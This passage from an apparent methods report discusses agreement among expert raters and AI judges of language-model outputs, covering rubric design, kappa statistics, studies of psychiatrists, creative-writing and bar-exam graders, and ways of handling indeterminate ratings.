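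### Splitting and rewriting criteria

A broad question such as "How good is this reply, from 1 to 5?" leaves each expert to decide what matters and how much. One fix is to replace it with several narrow yes-or-no questions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports that Mallinar and colleagues significantly improved agreement between raters this way. HealthBench applies the same approach with 48,562 criteria.

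More criteria mean more work, and someone must decide how many points each is worth. Experts who agree on every criterion might still disagree about those weights, but the disagreement doesn't show in the scores because the rubric's weights are fixed in advance.

An AI judge may also fail to score each criterion separately. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, had four judges score chatbot answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. Scores on most pairs of criteria had correlations above 0.93. It would be surprising if conciseness and safety were really so closely related, even though better chatbots may be better at most things. The judges' overall verdicts also didn't follow reliably from their scores on the five criteria. Those scores left 26% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts unexplained,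 and up to about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. These models are old and fairly weak, but the test is easy to repeat on newer ones.

Another approach is to keep the criteria but rewrite them until experts agree. Google's *Build an expert judge*, a guide for developers, recommends this for an example app that designs brand themes. Three designers write a rubric together, label 30 to 50 samples as pass or fail, and explain each label. If one designer takes "playful" to mean creative language and another bright colours, the explanations should reveal the difference. When kappa is below 0.61, the designers study the samples they disagreed on, revise the rubric and try again. A developer with only one expert can have that person relabel a random 10% of the samples a week later to test for occasion noise.

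This is sensible advice, but a kappa from 50 samples is imprecise. If two experts had a true kappa of 0.50, and passes and fails were equally common, they would still reach 0.61 by luck about one time in six. If they made only useless changes to the rubric and labelled 50 new samples after each one, they would have roughly an even chance of reaching 0.61 within four rounds. Relabelling the old samples would be worse, since the experts have already discussed the answers. Google recommends testing the finished judge on fresh samples, and the experts' agreement needs to be tested on fresh samples too.

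But detailed instructions can greatly reduce disagreement. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 60 people to three groups and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally find the post hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
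| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply the definition using detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition didn't reduce disagreement at all. People given only the definition tended to disagree about the same posts as people giving their personal opinions, so they were probably still relying on their own opinions. The guidelines did reduce disagreement, but they take much longer to write and learn than a definition. The participants were not experts, who might have started with more in common or been more reluctant to set their own views aside.

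### Changing the scale

The rating scale can also affect agreement, though some of the apparent gain comes from the statistic used to measure it. In *RECITE*, Ro and Abbasi-Asl (2026) had language models revise the eligibility criteria of clinical trials, which determine who may take part. The judge, GPT-4o, compared each revision with the one the trial's organisers had made and scored the match from 0 (no overlap) to 4 (fully equivalent). It separately decided whether the revision was acceptable. Ten experts rated 160 of the revisions, giving 200 ratings to compare with the judge's.

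The judge's weighted kappa with the experts was 0.694 on the five-level scale, within the range for experts with one another (0.531 to 0.823). Its kappa on the pass/fail question was only 0.292. Ro and Abbasi-Asl therefore made the five-level score their main measure, arguing that pass/fail ratings discard information about partial agreement.

They do discard it, but the two kappas are not directly comparable. Weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement. With the quadratic weights used here, a one-level difference counts a sixteenth as much as a difference between 0 and 4. Suppose an expert and a judge both spread their scores evenly over the five levels, agree exactly on half of the items and differ by one level on the rest. Their weighted kappa would be about 0.88. Ordinary kappa, which treats every difference as a complete miss, would be about 0.38 for the same scores.

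The judge and the experts may also have used different thresholds for the pass/fail question. GPT-4o gave 75% of its own revisions a score of at least 3, which means "largely equivalent", but called only 20% acceptable. If experts had agreed with all of those scores but accepted anything rated 3 or higher, their pass/fail kappa with the judge would have been only about 0.15. If so, defining "acceptable" might have raised agreement without changing the scale. The pass/fail kappa also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.286, so the true gap could be much smaller than it looks.

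A finer scale also has a practical drawback. Someone who has to approve or reject a revision still needs a cut-off, and a high weighted kappa doesn't show that the judge and the experts would agree on which revisions meet it.

Changing only the range of numbers has a smaller effect. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models score 150 items on three scales, all allowing fractions. The ICC between the two groups' average scores was 0.853 on a scale of 0 to 5, 0.805 on 0 to 10, and 0.840 on 0 to 100. But 0 to 10 worked best on MT-Bench, and 0 to 100 for judging whether two sentences had similar meanings. These benchmark rankings are uncertain because each benchmark contributed only 25 items.

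The differences between tasks were much larger. On the 0-to-5 scale, the ICC was 0.905 for sentence similarity and 0.517 for MT-Bench. The models' own scores also changed more between scales on open-ended tasks, so evaluators shouldn't assume that a 7 out of 10 is equivalent to a 3.5 out of 5.

### Counting only clear failures

Because borderline cases cause much disagreement, an evaluator can narrow the target to failures that hardly anyone would dispute. MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools millions of teachers use, did this with 21 AI judges, each looking for one kind of failure in the tools' output. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how false alarms had overwhelmed the staff who reviewed the reported failures. When a second model re-examined 140,000 of the reports, it did not confirm 94% of them.

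The team made three changes. It chose the judge model separately for each kind of failure. For most kinds, it ran the judge several times and flagged a response only if every run found a failure. It also softened the rubrics so that a failure had to be unambiguous or dominate the response. The old flattery rubric, for example, could flag a response for three phrases of praise, even if the response also gave a student specific corrections. The new one requires at least five phrases, obvious excess and praise that crowds out the teaching.

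The team tested the judges on 2,482 synthetic cases and checked the flags.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Confirmed failures | 24 | 43 |
| Precision (share of flags that were right) | 0.6% | 48.9% |

The improvement is large, but the two precision figures come from different procedures. People checked all 88 later flags, whereas the team used fixed rules to dismiss many of the earlier ones. The team also tuned the judges on these same cases, so the judges may do worse on new ones.

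The 49% also depends heavily on failures that are easy to verify. Of the 43 confirmed failures, 30 were malformed or cut-off responses. Among the other flags, the judges were right about 13 of 58, or 22%.

Rohlfs and colleagues did not separate the effects of the three changes, but for three of the judges they first kept the rubric fixed and required three failing runs instead of one, which reduced flags by about 40%. Purely random false alarms should have fallen much further, so most of the false alarms were probably repeatable mistakes, which running the same judge again can't remove. The team's records suggest that the rubrics were the main source of improvement.

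The drawback of a narrower target is that nobody knows how many moderate failures the judges now miss. The team checked only that the judges still caught severe failures, using 570 synthetic examples that people had confirmed as clear failures, and the judges caught all of them. For the judge with the fewest examples, just 12, a perfect score is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 74%. Missing moderate failures may be acceptable when staff use the flags to decide what to fix next and other safeguards protect students directly. Rohlfs and colleagues say it would not be acceptable in a system that moderates conversations as they happen.

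### Agreement about the rubric or about quality

A rubric can raise agreement without making the ratings more valid. If it defined a good medical reply as one with at least 200 words, doctors would agree almost perfectly, but their scores would be a poor measure of medical quality.

Röttger and colleagues distinguish *descriptive* annotation, in which people report their own beliefs, from *prescriptive* annotation, in which they apply one belief set out in the guidelines. Disagreement is part of what the researcher wants to learn in descriptive annotation, but in prescriptive annotation it is a sign of mistakes or unclear guidelines. The kappa of 0.78 in the Twitter experiment shows that people could apply the guidelines consistently, but they may have privately disagreed about which posts are hateful as much as the people in the other groups.

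Medical rubrics can miss serious errors. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted one medical error into each of a set of AI replies to questions from HealthBench and two other benchmarks. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, checked a sample and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet when the replies were scored with the rubrics, the most common result was a tie between the original and the altered version. On HealthBench, the original had about a 60% chance of scoring higher, counting ties as half, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

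Two other grading models gave similar results, so the main problem was that the rubrics lacked a criterion for the error. Wrong doses were among the errors the rubrics caught least well, although the reviewers agreed that these errors mattered. Two physicians could therefore agree on every criterion and both give a high score to a reply with a dangerous dose.

A criterion can also measure something other than its label suggests. In *ShellBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on everyday tasks, the "safety" criterion that agents failed most often required a plan to make sure someone would pick a child up from school. An answer that never mentioned the pickup also failed, so the criterion partly measured completeness. Raters might agree perfectly on whether an answer met this criterion while knowing little about how safe the answer was.

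Experts may not know their criteria until they start grading. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine people experienced in building AI products used a tool that helped them write criteria and turn them into automatic checks. As they graded more outputs, they redefined some criteria and added others, which the paper calls criteria drift. One participant wished the tool had made everyone look at 20 examples first. A rubric written before grading may therefore leave out things its writers care about, but revising it during grading makes it depend on which outputs they happened to see.

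Still, agreement about the rubric is sometimes all an evaluator needs. Röttger and colleagues consider neither kind of annotation better in general and recommend choosing by purpose. A social media company that wants to enforce its content policy needs labels that follow the policy, whatever the annotators think of it. Unlike an unexplained majority vote, written guidelines also show outsiders which belief the labels encode, so that they can challenge it.

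A rubric can settle what counts as a good answer when an organisation is entitled to decide that, but it can't settle whether a drug dose is safe. For questions like that, the rubric itself has to be tested, and one way is to plant errors and see whether the judge catches them. Farrow and colleagues found that the judge caught more errors with criteria written for a specific question than with general ones, though the specific criteria helped only if they covered the fact that was wrong. When they instead added a criterion for each known type of error, the judge caught 91% of invented evidence and 62% of wrong treatments, but it also often flagged real studies as invented, especially recent ones.

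Checking claims against web sources can catch errors that nobody anticipated. On 380 pairs of replies that the rubrics had scored equally, this method flagged the planted error about 78% of the time. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original replies, though some of those claims may have been wrong too.

Criteria drift can improve a rubric. For example, a doctor who sees a chatbot invent a study for the first time may realise that the rubric should penalise invented studies. To check whether such revisions are improvements, evaluators can stop changing the rubric, apply it to new replies and see whether its scores predict the judgments of experts who have never read it.

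## Disagreement between experts who apply different standards

Some disagreement remains even after evaluators have corrected careless mistakes, supplied missing facts and clarified vague criteria. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has been drinking more and that it is affecting his work. The reply is warm, gives practical advice and suggests seeing a doctor, but it doesn't say that it comes from an AI. One psychiatrist rates it highly because it makes the man more likely to seek help. Another rates it poorly because she believes a chatbot must always state its limits. Both noticed the omission, and each would give the same rating again next week, so their disagreement comes from what they value.

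The philosopher W. B. Gallie called ideas that produce such disputes *essentially contested concepts*. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) summarizes these as terms from politics, art and morality that competent people keep applying differently, though none of them is confused. Evidence cannot settle the disputes because the terms both describe and evaluate.

A contested concept differs from a vague one. "Tall" is vague because some people are neither clearly tall nor clearly not, but everyone agrees that it depends on height, and few would object to settling the borderline cases with a cut-off of 180 cm. "Good art" is contested because people disagree about which features matter and how much, so they can disagree about a work that nobody finds borderline. A definition would not settle this, because choosing one would mean taking a side. Wallach and colleagues therefore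 include contestedness among the things to examine when asking whether an instrument captures a concept.

### Three psychiatrists

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) argue that different standards explain why psychiatrists disagree about chatbot responses. They wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as depression, psychosis and ADHD, and collected 360 responses from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three certified psychiatrists rated every response on eight factors, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), without knowing which model wrote it. The psychiatrists had first spent 90 minutes together going through the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences.

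The table gives the ICC for a single rater, which counts differences in strictness as disagreement, along with Krippendorff's alpha and each psychiatrist's average score.

| Factor | ICC | Alpha | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
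| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Every ICC is below 0.40, the usual threshold for "poor" agreement. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses to users with hallucinations, suicidal thoughts or urges to self-harm. Ratings of these responses were on average 0.57 to 0.60 points from the three psychiatrists' mean, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small, at 0.14 points with a 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.26.

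In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different outlook. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a response could hurt someone and was fairly satisfied if it could not. B asked whether the person would seek help, and thought a safe but cold reply could fail by driving them away. C stressed that advice suited to one culture may be wrong for another, and that a chatbot knows little about its user. C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 on boundaries, explaining that a high mark required the chatbot to say it was an AI and not a professional. On the same measure, A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

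Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled, and that neither averaging nor better calibration would resolve it.

### How far the ratings support that conclusion

The interviews are good evidence that A and C applied different standards to boundaries. The evidence for the other factors is weaker, and some of the statistics show less than they seem to.

Three raters are too few to separate the effect of an outlook from the habits of the person who holds it. C may have been strict because of a concern with culture, or may be a strict rater in general. Distinguishing the two would require several psychiatrists with each outlook. The interviews also took place after the ratings, so the psychiatrists may have come up with some of their explanations later.

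A consistent difference in strictness could by itself produce the negative alpha on boundaries, which the paper interprets as evidence that the psychiatrists ranked responses in opposite orders. Suppose one rater gives every response a 4 and another gives every response a 2. They never rank two responses in opposite orders, but their scores differ on every response, while two scores drawn at random from the whole pool would differ only half the time. Disagreement is therefore about twice the rate expected by chance, so alpha is about 1 − 2 = −1.

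C gave a 2 for boundaries to 92% of all responses, so A's mark barely helps predict C's. According to the paper, C gave a 2 in 163 of the 170 cases where A gave a 4 (96%), but C also gave a 2 in 169 of the other 190 (89%). A and C had very different thresholds, and C's marks varied too little to show whether the two would have ranked the responses differently.

By a rough calculation, ignoring differences in strictness would raise the ICC for boundaries from 0.09 to between 0.2 and 0.3, which is still poor but no longer unusually low. The three psychiatrists' average scores for boundaries had a variance of 0.82, and the calculation assumes that each psychiatrist's own scores had a variance of 0.3 to 0.6, which fits what the paper reports about A and C. Strictness can't explain all the disagreement, because on active listening the average scores were close together and the ICC was still only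 0.295.

The remaining disagreement could come from different standards, but it could also be random error, because each psychiatrist rated each response only once. Some of it probably came from missing information. B remarked that a rater has to imagine the person receiving the reply, and that two raters may imagine different people. The chatbots may also have been similarly good on some factors, which would lower the ICC.

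On the printed rubric, a 5 for severity means "no foreseeable harm", so C's high scores for harm indicate that C saw the least danger. The paper interprets them as showing that C saw the most. If the psychiatrists followed the rubric, C found the responses safe but unsympathetic and unclear about their limits. This could also be a coherent outlook, but it is not the one the paper describes.

A clearer rubric might partly reduce even the dispute over boundaries. Under the current one, a response scores 2 if it has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans, and 4 if it clearly states the chatbot's role and recommends professional care where needed. A response that recommends a doctor and doesn't overstep, but has no disclaimer, fits neither description. If the rubric had separate items for disclosing that the response came from an AI and for suggesting professional help,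 A and C would probably have agreed on both nearly every time. They would still have disagreed about how much a missing disclaimer should count, which better wording can't settle.

Longer calibration might also have helped, but Jafari and colleagues did not try it. They argue that it could make experts conform without changing their minds. That is a real risk, and written guidelines carry it too, but it is still unclear how much of this disagreement would have remained after a second or third session.

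### Creative writing

People who judge fiction usually have no outcome to check their verdicts against, and they may reasonably want different things from a story. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects figures on how far experts agree. When experts gave stories a pass or fail on points of craft, kappa ranged from 0.27 for coherence to 0.39 for structure and pacing. Three comedians who rated the originality of 240 jokes had a kappa of 0.19.

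*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested AI judges in this field with WritingPreferenceBench, a set of paired texts including stories, poems, scripts and advertisements. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) describes how the benchmark's makers collected the human preferences. Eleven professional evaluators trained on a rubric for eight hours, compared with the psychiatrists' 90 minutes, and then scored texts from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional resonance. The makers kept a pair only if at least two of three evaluators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point. They also removed pairs with factual or grammatical errors or a large difference in length.

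Fourteen language models acting as judges picked the preferred text 53.9% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model reached 68.7% in English.

Disagreement among the evaluators could explain part of this. Requiring two out of three evaluators to agree is a weak requirement, because when three people choose between two texts, at least two must agree unless someone calls a tie. If each evaluator independently picked the better text 70% of the time, a judge that always picked the better text would match the majority in only 78% of cases.

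But most of the judges scored far below 78%. The best reward model, a model trained on human preferences to score answers, reached 81.8% in English. The evaluators' preferences were therefore predictable, but most AI judges failed to predict them. Removing errors and differences in length may have taken away the cues that judges rely on elsewhere. The models were from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

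AI and human ratings can also measure different qualities under the same name. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, had people and an AI judge rate 100 stories by human writers and 100 by language models. People found the two groups about equally creative, at 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5. The judge gave every machine-written story a 5. Its creativity scores correlated most strongly with how elaborate a story was, while people's correlated with novelty, originality and surprise. The judge's and people's rankings of the human-written stories for surprise were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.01).

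Some studies find closer agreement among experts. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) cites work by Baer, Kaufman and Gentile that found "an extremely high level of interrater agreement" on teenagers' poems, stories and essays. In *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025), two annotators agreed closely on the creativity of literary texts, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched their average well. Teenagers' writing may vary more in quality than professional work, which would make agreement easier. Reported agreement also depends on the statistic used, because a large panel's average can be highly reliable even if its members often disagree.

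### What an averaged score means

When experts apply different standards, their average score is a compromise, and the compromise depends on how the evaluator measures fit. Suppose three examiners give an essay 1, 7 and 8 out of 10, and a developer trains a judge to predict their scores. The score $s$ that minimises the total squared error

$$(s-1)^2+(s-7)^2+(s-8)^2$$

is the mean, 5.3. The score that minimises the total absolute error, $|s-1|+|s-7|+|s-8|$, is the median, 7. So one developer gets a judge that gives scores no examiner would give, and another gets a judge that ignores the dissenter. Neither has chosen between the standards deliberately.

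In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners graded the same 15 answers to questions modelled on the Thai bar exam, using the official grading regulation and model answers. They agreed fairly well on 12 of the answers, with an alpha of 0.73. The other three answers reached the right conclusion but never cited the decisive section of the law. Examiner A called their reasoning unusable and gave them scores of 1 or 2, while B and C gave them scores between 6 and 8. The regulation has no rule for such an omission. The usual pass mark is about half, so averaging the scores would make these answers borderline, even though none of the examiners considered them so.

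The team gave 26 AI judges the same materials. On the three disputed answers, 22 judges averaged 5 or more, and 16 of them fell within B and C's range of 6 to 8. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to A's scores, and only on two of the three answers. Across all 15 answers, three leading models had an alpha of 0.77 with each other, compared with 0.36 for the examiners. Much of this difference arose because no judge consistently agreed with A, so the higher alpha alone does not show that the judges were better graders.

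Three answers to one question are little evidence for a general claim. The Bar Council could also end this dispute by amending its regulation. Until it does, a developer who picks the judge that best matches the panel will tend to pick one that agrees with B and C, because they outnumber A. If the panel had included two examiners like A, the developer might have chosen a different judge.

The choice of panel members therefore matters as much as their number. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared how crowd workers and screened experts judged the same pairs of chatbot answers, with two people from each group judging each pair. The two experts disagreed with each other on half of the pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where both groups were unanimous, the experts' verdict differed from the crowd's 23.6% of the time, and the two groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Three AI judges each agreed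 with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points, but Jha could not establish why.

Both groups still ranked the six chatbots in the same order. Average scores can therefore produce the same ranking even though individual verdicts depend on which group gave them. Jha warns against relying on this for longer rankings, because if ten chatbots were spread evenly over the same range of scores, switching groups would change the ranking 86% of the time.

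Labels can represent an even narrower group. *LitBench* (2025), a benchmark for creative writing, takes its preferences from Reddit votes and acknowledges that it reflects the consensus of the people who vote there. A judge that scores well on it tends to agree with those voters, whose tastes may differ from those of a publisher's customers.

### When AI judges take a side

Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, tested whether AI judges can help settle the matter when two groups of people reach opposite results. They used three published evaluations of text-generating systems. Other researchers had repeated each evaluation twice, and one repetition agreed with the original while the other contradicted it. Huidrom and Belz gave the same tasks to 12 groups of AI judges. The groups agreed strongly with each other,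 with the original evaluations and with the repetitions that supported them. With one partial exception, they contradicted the other repetitions. Huidrom and Belz conclude that the results the judges support are probably more reliable.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because each evaluation compared very few systems. One had only three, so a high correlation could easily arise by chance. Another compared meeting summaries written by six programs and by people. The judges' scores correlated with the original scores at 0.89 to 0.97, mostly because both rated the human summaries far above the rest. Without the human summaries, the correlations fall to between 0.21 and 0.57, so the judges were little help in ranking the programs.

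The third evaluation, of basketball reports, is the most interesting. As an example, the table shows one group of judges' scores for coherence, on a scale from −100 to 100.

| Source of the report | Original | Contradicting repetition | AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 46.3 | −0.4 | 40.0 |
| Macro | 10.4 | 0.4 | 14.2 |
| Hier | 4.6 | −10.4 | 13.3 |
| ED+CC | −8.3 | −15.0 | −16.7 |
| Fixed template | −52.9 | 25.4 | −50.8 |

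The two human evaluations correlate at −0.57, but almost all of this disagreement comes from the template, a program that fills player statistics into stock sentences. Without the template, the correlation is 0.75. The correlations for conciseness and grammar also turn positive, from −0.62 to 0.76 and from −0.42 to 0.66. These figures are very rough because only four systems remain, but the pattern is the same for all three criteria.

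Huidrom and Belz suggest that the team whose repetition contradicted the original evaluation may have reversed the signs of its scores by mistake. That doesn't fit the coherence scores well, because reversing them would put ED+CC first, and every other evaluation rated it below average. The readers in that repetition may instead have liked the template's plain, predictable reports. If so, neither evaluation was mistaken, and the judges' agreement with the original shows only that they rate reports more like its readers did.

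An error is more plausible in the evaluation of meeting summaries, where the scores from the contradicting repetition were unrelated to every other set of scores. In that case, the AI judges' scores were a useful warning to check the data.

Agreement among the judges adds little evidence in either case. Nine of the 12 groups were different combinations of the same six models, and even separate models tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, so the ten provide about as much evidence as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or 3.5, independent judges. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), judges predicted the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. The judges agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than with the real outcomes.

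### Naming one standard

An evaluator can decide whose standard the judge should follow and state that choice openly. A crisis hotline, for example, might adopt C's rule that a chatbot must always say it is an AI. The judge then has a definite target, and people who prefer another rule can see what they are objecting to. Jafari and colleagues point out that choosing a standard is harder for a general chatbot, because no one can tell in advance whether its next user will be mildly curious or in danger.

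Even when the target of evaluation is definite, an AI judge may be unable to match it, as a study of human rights law shows. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) examined ten cases in which the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. A legal expert and two computer programs each picked out passages that might explain the finding, which gave 30 sets of passages. A second expert, Expert B, judged whether each set supported the finding and whether the set was sufficient to reach it. Three AI judges then answered the same questions, with or without examples of B's verdicts and comments on other sets. The table gives their kappa with B.

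| Judge | Sufficient, no examples | Sufficient, with examples | Supports, no examples | Supports, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.03 | 0.20 | −0.23 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

The best result, 0.40, has a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.71, and most of the other intervals include zero. B's examples helped Gemma but not Llama. When the team rewrote B's comments in more formal language, agreement on support fell for all three judges. The sample of 30 sets is very small, and the models are old, so stronger judges might well do better. But in this study, removing disagreement between experts from the target did not by itself produce a good match.

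Even a perfect match would have shown only that the judge agreed with B. Four experts had worked out the guidelines together over 12 practice cases, but only B gave the verdicts, so B's mistakes and personal views became part of the target. It would be safer to write the standard down and have several experts who accept it apply it independently. Their random errors would partly cancel, and their agreement would show whether the standard is clear enough to follow.

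Evaluators can also fit a separate judge to each expert. Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-judge for Personalized Creative Judgment*, did this for experts who had rated stories, and their method matched the individual experts better than ordinary fine-tuning did. A publisher could use such judges to predict what each of its editors would think of a story, but it would still have to decide whose opinion counts.

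### Scoring each standard separately

People who disagree about which answer is better may still agree about what each answer is like. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), pairs of AI judges picked the same winner only 49.8% of the time on a set of deliberately contentious comparisons, but they agreed on the answers' individual attributes 84.3% of the time. A small study with people found a similar pattern. If this holds for experts, much of their disagreement is about how to weigh the attributes, and a judge can score the attributes without choosing the weights.

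Suppose reply X scores 5 for empathy and 2 for boundaries, and reply Y scores 3 and 4. If empathy has weight $w$ and boundaries $1-w$, the totals are

$$X = 5w + 2(1-w) = 2+3w, \qquad Y = 3w + 4(1-w) = 4-w.$$

X is better if $w$ is above one half, and Y is better if it is below. If an evaluator publishes all four scores, readers can apply their own weights. An equally weighted average alone would show only a tie at 3.5.

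This works only if the judge can score each attribute independently, and the judges that Feuer and colleagues tested mostly could not. Experts can also disagree about a single attribute. A and C disagreed about boundaries as well as how much boundaries matter, so a single boundaries score would still hide their dispute. A fixed list may also leave out what makes a creative work valuable. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* cites an argument by Zou and Xu that a good story may be valuable in a way its evaluator did not anticipate.

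### Reporting the spread

An evaluator could report the examiners' individual scores for the Thai essay, 1, 7 and 8, instead of the average, 5.3. Readers could then see the minority view and where a decision needs more care. Jafari and colleagues recommend that strong disagreement among experts trigger human review or more cautious behaviour by the chatbot. They also recommend that experts state their outlook before they start, so that users of the data can see which outlook produced which rating.

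The spread in experts' scores can also show which conclusions hold under every standard. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers graded Korean essays by students and four language models. They ranked the models differently, but each gave every model a higher average score than the students. Researchers could report with some confidence that the models outscored the students, and leave the ranking of the models open.

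The spread has to come from people, at least for now. An evaluator might hope to save money by running several AI judges and treating their disagreement as an estimate of how much experts would disagree. In the Thai study this would have missed examiner A almost entirely. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested the idea on sentence pairs that 100 people had labelled, and found that shared errors severely limit how well a panel of models captures human disagreement. (Validation methods that accept more than one reasonable rating for an item also need people to supply those ratings.)

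A few experts give only an uncertain estimate of how much experts disagree. If a fifth of examiners hold a particular view, a random panel of three will include none of them about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). A small panel can therefore be unanimous even when serious dissent exists.

### Giving no single score

Sometimes an evaluator should not combine the standards. It can still rank one reply above another if that reply is better on every standard, because no choice of weights would reverse the order. If each reply is better on a different standard, the evaluator reports the pair as unranked. This partial ranking may leave many pairs undecided, but it does not present a choice of values as a measurement.

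Withholding a score has a considerable drawback. Developers who train a model on a judge's scores usually need a single number or a winner, and a company with two versions of a chatbot has to release one of them. Withholding the score leaves that decision to someone who can explain why, for users in distress, a clear disclaimer should count for more or less than a warm reply.

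## Validating a judge when more than one rating is reasonable

Experts can disagree because they apply different standards, but a single expert can also find more than one rating reasonable. Suppose a moderator has to say whether the comment "Well done, genius" is an insult. It could be praise or sarcasm, so she would accept either answer. The form allows only one, and she picks "No". If an AI judge answers "Yes", an evaluator who compares their answers will count a mistake, even though the moderator would have accepted "Yes" too.

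To handle cases like this, Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters mark every reasonable option. They published an early version of their framework as *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025).

### Ambiguity and vagueness

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why an item may have several reasonable ratings. A task is *ambiguous* if it gives too little information to identify one interpretation, and *vague* if it doesn't make clear where to draw the line. For example, the comment "Well done, genius" is ambiguous to a moderator who can't see the rest of the conversation. A rule against "disrespect" is vague if it doesn't explain how much rudeness counts.

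*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that a detailed rubric can remove ambiguity and still leave vagueness. One of its examples is a judge that OpenAI proposed for detecting political bias in ChatGPT's answers. The judge's rubric lists specific faults, including asymmetric coverage of an issue. This clarifies what "bias" means, but raters may still differ over how lopsided an answer has to be to count as biased.

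Ignoring indeterminacy can make an AI system look worse than it is. In the 2024 paper's simulation, evaluations with a single gold label underestimated true performance. The paper proposes reporting a range when evaluators know only roughly which items are indeterminate. For example, if a model matches correct gold labels on 70 of 100 items and gives reasonable answers on up to 12 of the other 30, its true performance is between 70% and 82%.

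### What a forced choice hides

In a *forced choice*, the rater must pick exactly one option. A *response set* contains every option the rater considers reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, the possible response sets are Yes alone, No alone, and both.

Suppose people rate whether a comment is toxic, and 30% would accept only Yes, 30% only No, and 40% both. When people who accept both have to choose, they pick No three times in four. An AI judge that rates the comment many times accepts only Yes, only No, or both in the same proportions, but when it accepts both and has to choose, it picks Yes three times in four.

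| | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only Yes | 30% | 30% |
| Accept only No | 30% | 30% |
| Accept both | 40% | 40% |
| **Choose Yes when forced** | 30% + ¼ × 40% = **40%** | 30% + ¾ × 40% = **60%** |
| **Choose No when forced** | 30% + ¾ × 40% = **60%** | 30% + ¼ × 40% = **40%** |
| **Include Yes in the response set** | **70%** | **70%** |
| **Include No in the response set** | **70%** | **70%** |

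The majority label is No for people and Yes for the judge, so the usual comparison counts this item against the judge. But the judge accepts each answer as often as people do. They differ only in which answer they pick when both seem reasonable and only one is allowed.

Guerdan and colleagues write this relation as

$$O = F\theta.$$

Here $\theta$ is the distribution of response sets, $F$ contains the probabilities of picking each option from each set, and $O$ is the distribution of forced choices that an evaluator observes. For the people in the example,

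$$\begin{pmatrix}0.4\\0.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0.25\\0&1&0.75\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.3\\0.3\\0.4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows of $F$ stand for choosing Yes and No, and its columns stand for the sets {Yes}, {No} and {Yes, No}. The judge has the same $\theta$, but the {Yes, No} column of its $F$ has 0.75 for Yes and 0.25 for No.

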